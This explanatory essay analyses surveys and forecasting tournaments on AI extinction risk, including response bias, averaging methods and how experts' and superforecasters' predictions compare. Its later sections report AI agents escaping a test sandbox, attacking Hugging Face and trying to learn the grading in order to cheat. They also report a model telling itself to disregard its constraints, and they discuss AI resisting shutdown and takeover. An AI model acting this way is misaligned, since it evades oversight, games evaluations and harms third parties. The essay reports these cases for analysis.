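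In early 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from people whom AI Impacts had invited to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing risk carefully.

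Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He thinks such vague talk distracts from more urgent harms that AI is already causing.

Dietterich is right about the assumption in the five-outcome question, but it can't explain the headline figures, because the direct questions don't make that assumption and researchers' answers to them were as high or higher. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because a respondent with no mechanism in mind has little to base a number on, and AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents to justify their numbers. His own case also shows that someone can complete the survey without endorsing it.

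Others objected that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of effort into AI risk. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. In the FAQ she adds that much of the survey's funding goes to paying respondents, to raise the response rate and so reduce bias. She says it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that while trying to bias the result. The funding is a reason to check the methods, which AI Impacts has made fairly easy by publishing its questions and anonymised data.

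Grace defends the project mainly by arguing that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax, and somebody had to ask to find out. For this purpose the estimates need only be sincere and come from a fair sample of the field, even if they're inaccurate.

### Who took part

Dietterich saw the questions, disliked their slant and left, and people who leave for that reason could bias the sample. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened AI Impacts' survey left without answering anything, which limits how many could have left for the same reason. If all 492 would have put the risk below 10%, adding them would lower the share who gave at least 10% on the general question from 47% to about 40%. This overstates the problem, because people could see only three pages before they had to answer something,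 and extinction didn't come up until the third. Of the people who started answering, 95% finished.

A far larger group, about 15,000 people, never opened the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it carried the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so recipients who knew the survey could guess that it would ask about risk. Grace says that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, and that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. Some people stay away because of the consequences they expect from such research. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve used it, and two of those mentioned wanting to prevent such consequences.

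For the 2023 round, AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports the differences.

| Group | How often they took part | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | same 5% median as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad |
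| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% of everyone |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | 10% median among those who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% in Europe and North America |

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, guessed that senior people with full inboxes would be less likely to reply. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. The table supports her guess, but well-cited authors gave almost the same answers as everyone else. Correcting for the underrepresentation of researchers in Asia would, if anything, raise the estimated risk. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Checking for differences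 between respondents and non-respondents can't fix that, because AI Impacts never invited people who publish only at those conferences.

These comparisons of public profiles can show whether professors replied more often than engineers, but not whether people's views on extinction affected who replied, since two professors with identical careers may hold opposite views. Grace's best evidence on this point comes from respondents who said they had thought only a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn about AI, and their median was also 5%. So campaigners did not create the 5% median, though they could still have raised the mean or the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

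### How large the bias could be

In a reply to Grace on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter called "lilly" argued that a 15% response rate makes the results nearly useless for judging what the field believes. Leading medical journals generally want surveys to have a response rate of at least 60%. Lilly suggested inviting a smaller random sample and paying them $100 each. Grace answered that AI Impacts had offered $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied.

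In December 2024, about one invitation in ten led to a reply, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all those who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, to about 95%, if they all would have given 10% or more. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how strongly people's views affect their willingness to answer.

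Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, made that assumption explicit in the same discussion. He took the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% risk and supposed that such worried people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. The calculation is easiest in odds:

true odds = observed odds ÷ how many times likelier worried people are to reply

An observed share of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives odds of 0.22, or a true share of about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. The same adjustment would lower the 51% from December 2024 to about 26%.

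| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others | True share if the survey shows 40% | True share if the survey shows 51% |
|---|---|---|
| two-thirds as likely | 50% | 61% |
| equally likely | 40% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 41% |
| twice as likely | 25% | 34% |
| three times as likely | 18% | 26% |

Christiano considers a factor of three implausible and would be surprised even by a factor of two. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and the largest differences he saw between groups, such as academia and industry, were a factor of about 1.5. He expects opinions about risk to affect who replies by at most that much, so an observed 40% could really be as low as 30% or as high as 50%.

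Christiano's estimate seems reasonable, although it rests on a general sense of how strongly such things tend to be related, not on any measurement of this survey. Lilly's contrary evidence was weaker still. It came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said the results didn't match the mood among colleagues. But even if Christiano is wrong and the factor is three, about 26% of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance. The median would then be below 10%, however, and might be 5% or less.

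The survey probably has too few respondents from the leading AI companies, partly because of industry researchers' low response rate. This makes little difference to an estimate of the whole field's opinion. If staff at those companies were 5% of the field (an invented figure) and the survey missed all of them, including them would move the 51% to somewhere between 48% and 53%, whatever they think. The shortage matters much more to someone who wants to know what the people who see new systems first think. The equal medians for industry and academia don't show this, because "industry" covers everyone who works for a company, most of whom have never worked with an unreleased frontier model.

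### Three ways to average

Suppose that five researchers give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 70%. Their mean is about 20% and their median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which combines the answers as odds:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

The odds for these five answers are about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.333 and 2.333. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.053, or a probability of about 5%. This is close to the median because the answers are spread almost evenly on either side of 5% when we compare their odds as ratios. Changing one answer at a time shows how the three averages differ.

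| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 25, 70% | 20.2% | 5% | 5.0% |
| lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 20.2% | 5% | 1.3% |
| highest answer rises to 99% | 26.0% | 5% | 10.1% |

The mean is the right summary if you think that one of the five has the correct view and you have no idea which. You would then have a one-in-five chance of facing a 70% risk, and that possibility alone adds 14 percentage points to the mean. But disagreement among optimists hardly changes the mean, because an estimate of one in a thousand has almost the same effect on it as an estimate of one in a million.

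The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't matter how far above or below it the others are. Jokes, typing errors and misread questions therefore have little effect on it. Using the median makes sense if you suspect that the extreme answers are mostly noise, but it is a poor choice if the person who answered 70% knows something the others don't, because the median would be the same if that person had answered 6%.

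Taking the geometric mean of odds means treating a move from 1% to 0.1% as about as big a change of mind as a move from 50% to 91%. That suits people who have weighed the evidence carefully enough for their small numbers to be meaningful, but it works badly when people answer carelessly. A single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero, and in the 2022 round of the ESPAI a quarter of respondents gave a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Anyone using this method has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which number they pick.

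Blake, who prefers the geometric mean of odds, argued in comments on Grace's post that AI Impacts' means and medians are probably closer to 50% than they should be. He is right about the mean, because a few high answers pull it up. His objection doesn't apply to the median, which is the same whether we list the answers as probabilities or as odds.

AI Impacts faces the same choice with dates, where some respondents answer "never", which would make an ordinary mean infinite. It fits a curve to each person's three answers to show how the probability rises over time, and averages the curves year by year. Someone who says "never" adds almost nothing to the average in any year. Blake worries that the fitted curves assume a particular shape, which three points can't confirm.

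In the December 2024 survey, the choice of average affects the result about as much as a threefold difference in who replies. The mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%. A rough estimate of the geometric mean of odds, using only the quartiles that Hanania cites (1%, 10% and 25%), is about 7%. The true figure would be lower if many people answered 0%.

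## Who has predicted AI better, researchers or trained forecasters?

Surveys can show what researchers believe about AI risk, but not how well they predict AI. AI experts have predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than trained forecasters, although both groups underestimated it. The two groups have been about equally accurate on short-term questions about the world more generally. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction differ by a factor of about eight, and their records so far don't show which group is right.

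### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. About thirty of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

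Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. At the end, each team also read another team's written arguments.

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The closer their predictions, the higher their scores. The institute also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

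Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

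The gap is smaller for later dates. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', compared with 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could become dangerous. The factor of 200 deserves little weight, though, because at such low probabilities an estimate of one in a million is hard to distinguish from "I don't know".

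The groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause mass death at all, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate for 2100 by its catastrophe estimate suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts 25%. This is rough, since a ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believed. Doubters in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That argument may explain why both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it doesn't explain much of the difference between them.

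Neither event includes disempowerment, which the ESPAI's direct questions do cover, so the superforecasters' 0.38% isn't comparable with machine learning researchers' 5% or 10%.

The tournament's experts weren't a random sample of machine learning researchers either. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will end the world.

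### Why months of argument changed few minds

Neither side moved the other much, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if they were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views, which is easier when they will never learn the correct answer. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues point to the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

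The first of those patterns also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger will come from much more capable AI has no reason to make dramatic forecasts about the next two years. It is harder to excuse the participants for overestimating other people's worry, because they had spent months reading what those people thought.

Some participants blamed the format. One complained in the comments on the institute's announcement that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the details. The same participant found it hard to feel connected to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that anyone could settle such a complicated subject in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

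The institute tried the format under more favourable conditions in its next study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were experts worried about AI risk and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and discussed their differences online and in video calls.

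The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit the discussions for their changes of mind. If poor communication had been the main reason for the deadlock in 2022, the discussions should have done more to end it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics tended to find theoretical arguments unconvincing but said a real demonstration would worry them more. The worried participants would relax somewhat if years went by without one. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only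 about 5% of the gap of twenty percentage points, or roughly one point.

The two groups nearly agreed about the much longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by greatly reducing the population, making people miserable or causing extinction. The worried group gave 40%. The sceptics thought powerful AI could do serious harm, but they doubted that it would bring disaster this century and expected people to have more time to respond.

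If the two sides expect similar things before 2030, checking their forecasts for those years can't show which of them is right about 2100. In the tournament, too, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators.

### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

The experts and superforecasters did differ about some AI milestones, and the experts were closer. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about tests of AI ability: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned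 to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That is a real advantage, but the four results are not independent. General improvements in language models raised scores on all of these tests, so anyone who underestimated those improvements was likely to get all four wrong. The experts also underestimated progress, giving Olympiad gold by 2025 about one chance in twelve.

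In green technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and green technology, the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters. Four related AI questions aren't enough to tell whether the AI experts understood their field better or simply shared a tendency to expect great things of the technology they study, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

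Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

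The institute then checked whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of the risks by 2100. It divided them into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A weak relationship could still exist, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. But the result is evidence against assuming that good forecasters must be either calm or alarmed about AI.

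Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower estimates of risk, according to Hadshar. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, although that group had only five people. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew from earlier discussions, and it is doubtful that this makes them better at forecasting extinction.

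### Forecasts for 2025

People who worry a lot about AI can forecast its near-term progress quite well, judging by a review from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review covers forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey on the AI Digest website. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. Some 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

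| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
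| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. Forecasts about AI's effects on the world were less accurate. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and far fewer Americans than expected ranked technology as their top concern.

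Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat but underestimated how much the models could help a non-expert. For anyone interested in catastrophe, this miss matters more than the good forecasts about coding tests, because it concerned an ability that could kill people and was made by a group already very worried about AI.

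Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges did for the five AI tests, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents were therefore too confident about revenue, which was also what they predicted least accurately.

Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted scores on these tests slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. Two people can evidently agree on next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when machines will outdo humans at everything, because they disagree about what the tests measure.

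We can't tell from these results whether the respondents would have beaten superforecasters, because no comparison group answered the same questions. The respondents were also self-selected from people who saw the survey on social media or in a newsletter. But the results show that people with high estimates of AI risk can also make sensible forecasts of AI progress.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

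In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved. The full panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). On this question, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave answers (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

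The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about fifteen months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal AI system with the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verified the proof the next day.

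Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Once the 2040 question resolves as a yes, an expert who said 81% will score 0.04, one who said 60% will score 0.16 and one who said 30% will score 0.49. The experts who expected faster progress clearly did better, but a single event can't refute a 30% forecast, since events with a 30% chance often happen. The reasons some people gave for low forecasts now look weaker than the forecasts themselves. Several had argued that AI of the current kind couldn't do truly creative mathematics, or that the problems would require entirely new kinds of AI system.

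The earlier deadlines are less useful because of the prize's rules, which Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, at least two years after a solution is published in a suitable outlet. Mayland therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance. He will get an excellent score for that forecast, even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026.

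The scores for the 2030 forecasts may also depend on how long official recognition takes. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently" been settled and called its process "deliberately unhurried". Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven prize problems to be solved, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010. A similar delay would push recognition of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis past 2030. Someone who gave 10% for 2030 because they thought machines lack imagination could then score better than Mayland, who gave 40%. The 2040 forecasts are a fairer test, because the institute should have finished its process by then.

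Neither researchers nor forecasters did better in this case. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Different kinds of experts also gave similar answers, though people within each group disagreed.

Not everyone close to the technology expected AI to solve a Millennium problem so soon either. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, though a rival, OpenAI, solved it first. OpenAI set its new model to work on the six unsolved problems on September 1, 2026, and published the Navier–Stokes proof a week later. Its own researchers had not expected this. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown told reporters,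 according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

Mayland's 40% for 2030, and his 80% for 2040, depended mostly on how far he trusted Hassabis. He told Reynolds that much of forecasting is judging which insiders to believe, because nobody can know everything. When a superforecaster does well on a question about AI, some of the credit may therefore belong to a researcher who spoke publicly, though the forecaster still needed the skill to tell that researcher from the ones who were exaggerating.

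### The 2026 estimates of mass death

In late spring 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr, a Greek business site citing Bloomberg, gives the medians, which can be compared with those for a similar question in the 2022 tournament.

| Group and year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
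| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, going from almost six times the superforecasters' median to about twice. A different mix of experts could easily account for that fall, since the 2022 figures come from about thirty people, many of them close to the effective altruism movement. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters won the argument.

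The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 barely changed, but their estimate for 2030 was ten times higher than in 2022, even though only about half as much time was left for the catastrophe to happen. The 2030 estimate was still only one in a thousand, and the two rounds may not have included the same superforecasters, but the increase suggests that they now take the near-term danger more seriously.

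Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute asked them to assume rapid progress in AI. These forecasts came before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026. A superforecaster who took those breakthroughs as a sign of rapid progress might now give a figure closer to 5% than to 2.4% for 2100, though the institute has published no newer estimate to confirm this.

### From short-term accuracy to long-run risk

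Superforecasters have proved themselves in public competitions, mostly by predicting events within about two years. People often cite this record as a reason to prefer their low estimates of extinction, and superforecasters also have less stake than AI experts in the importance of AI. But in the tournament they were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they did worse on AI progress. Assuming that tomorrow will resemble today works very well for most short-term questions, but it would fail badly if AI were about to transform the world.

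Skill at one kind of forecasting doesn't always carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, for example, describes AI forecasters that match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, they did significantly worse. Humans may transfer their skills more easily, but nobody has shown that superforecasters can predict unprecedented events decades ahead. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field of predicting advanced AI.

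Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may have underestimated the danger too, which would favour the experts' higher numbers. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Their answers help to test this inference. If the superforecasters were less worried only because they expected slow progress, the assumption should have brought their estimates close to the experts'. Hadshar gives the medians for the people who answered.

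| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100, but the experts also raised theirs, which was still six times as high. Some of the increase may not be about AI, because the follow-up question didn't specify a cause of human extinction and people could have included nuclear war and pandemics.

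Extending the deadline to 2200 closed more of the gap. A superforecaster who now expects AGI around 2030 would be allowing seventy years for it to cause extinction by 2100, which is between the thirty years in the table's second row and the 130 in its third. Based on the superforecasters' earlier answers, that person might reasonably estimate the risk at between 1% and 3%. That is several times the original 0.38%, and roughly half or less of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

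The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. In the tournament, worried participants argued that AI systems might resist being shut down and that safety work was falling behind. Others replied that people would defend themselves and wouldn't hand critical systems to machines they didn't trust. AI's scores on mathematics tests aren't evidence for either side, so someone could predict AI's progress in mathematics accurately and still be wrong about whether AI will take over.

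The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so if he does, the experts will again have been less wrong about the speed of AI. Questions about how AI systems behave would give more useful evidence about the danger. For example, both the worried experts and the sceptics said in 2023 that learning whether METR had found systems that can copy themselves and avoid shutdown would change their minds a little.

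## Are machine learning researchers the right experts?

Machine learning researchers are the right experts on how training shapes AI systems, what those systems can do and how they fail. But the probability of an AI takeover also depends on governments, armies and biology laboratories, and few machine learning researchers know more about those than other well-informed people do. Their estimates deserve some weight, though much less than a structural engineer's opinion of a bridge. Because researchers learn from the same papers and colleagues, more than a thousand of their answers may provide only as much information as about ten independent opinions.

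### The case for deferring to researchers

People who train AI systems know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how a system behaved before they corrected it and how well the correction worked. They also see some failures first. In September 2026, OpenAI announced several new cases of misalignment, according to Scripps News. In one case, which hardly anyone outside the company could have found, an unreleased model generated an instruction to itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

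Another example is the incident of July 2026, when agents escaped from the isolated environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was graded so that they could cheat. People who work with such agents every day are better placed than other readers of these findings to judge whether the failure was a fluke or is likely to get worse as the agents improve.

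People with more access to AI development also seem more concerned about its risks. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may worry because they know more, but Anthropic's founders set it up partly out of concern about AI risk, so its longest-serving staff may already have been the most worried when they joined.

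Many researchers also say things that count against their own work, and we usually trust people more when they speak against their own interests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he calls absurdly high. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

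This argument is strongest for people like Nanda, whose employer would lose from a slowdown. A university researcher might lose nothing if OpenAI slowed down, and might even welcome a chance to catch up. Support for a slowdown also isn't overwhelming in the larger surveys. In the ESPAI's December 2024 round, only about a third of respondents preferred slower progress. The share who wanted it much slower had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous round, according to Portfolio.

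Anyone who defers to researchers also has to take their less alarming opinions seriously. In the 2023 round, 55% of the 671 people asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them may still worry about AI but think the public worries about the wrong things. Researchers also admit gaps in their understanding. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a particular choice.

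### What else a takeover depends on

For an AI takeover to happen, somebody has to build a system capable of it, the system has to try, developers and governments have to fail to stop it early, and the system has to overcome whatever people do next. The probability of a takeover is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it. If, for illustration, those were 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, the probability of a takeover would be 10%.

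Knowledge of machine learning helps mostly with the first two steps. Suppose a researcher knew the probabilities of those two steps exactly, but could only say that each of the others was between 10% and 90%. The overall probability could then be anything from 0.4% to 32%, a range that spans a factor of 81.

Researchers are not sure about the second step either. In the 2023 ESPAI, they rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

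Specialists in the other subjects are often unimpressed by what AI researchers say about their fields. Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, told CNN that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear facilities are physically separated from the public internet. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a second doctorate in microbiology, compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. He added that plans for chemical weapons are already online, but that laws and supply controls make the weapons hard to build.

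Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such details are irrelevant because an AI that could keep improving itself would find methods nobody has imagined, and so wouldn't need to seize existing nuclear weapons. If he is right, the first two steps matter far more than the others, and researchers' knowledge counts for more. But the claim is hard to test, because its proponents can answer any obstacle a biologist describes by saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine would get round it. Xing calls this "handwaving" and says laws need a chain of physical evidence.

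Estimating AI risk takes knowledge of politics as well as biology. A writer in *Who are the real AI experts?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI systems would cooperate with each other, how much rivalry between countries such as the United States and China matters, and how much good regulation can do. The writer then asks who is an expert on which assumptions are realistic. No profession covers them all, and an economist or a historian of arms control may know more about some of them than someone who designs neural networks.

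Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, trusts insiders more on some questions than on others. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he considers Jacob Coxon well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says that some of Coxon's other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. We can do the same with a p(doom) estimate by giving more weight to a researcher's view of how AI systems will behave than to their view of how governments will respond.

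### When to trust an expert's intuition

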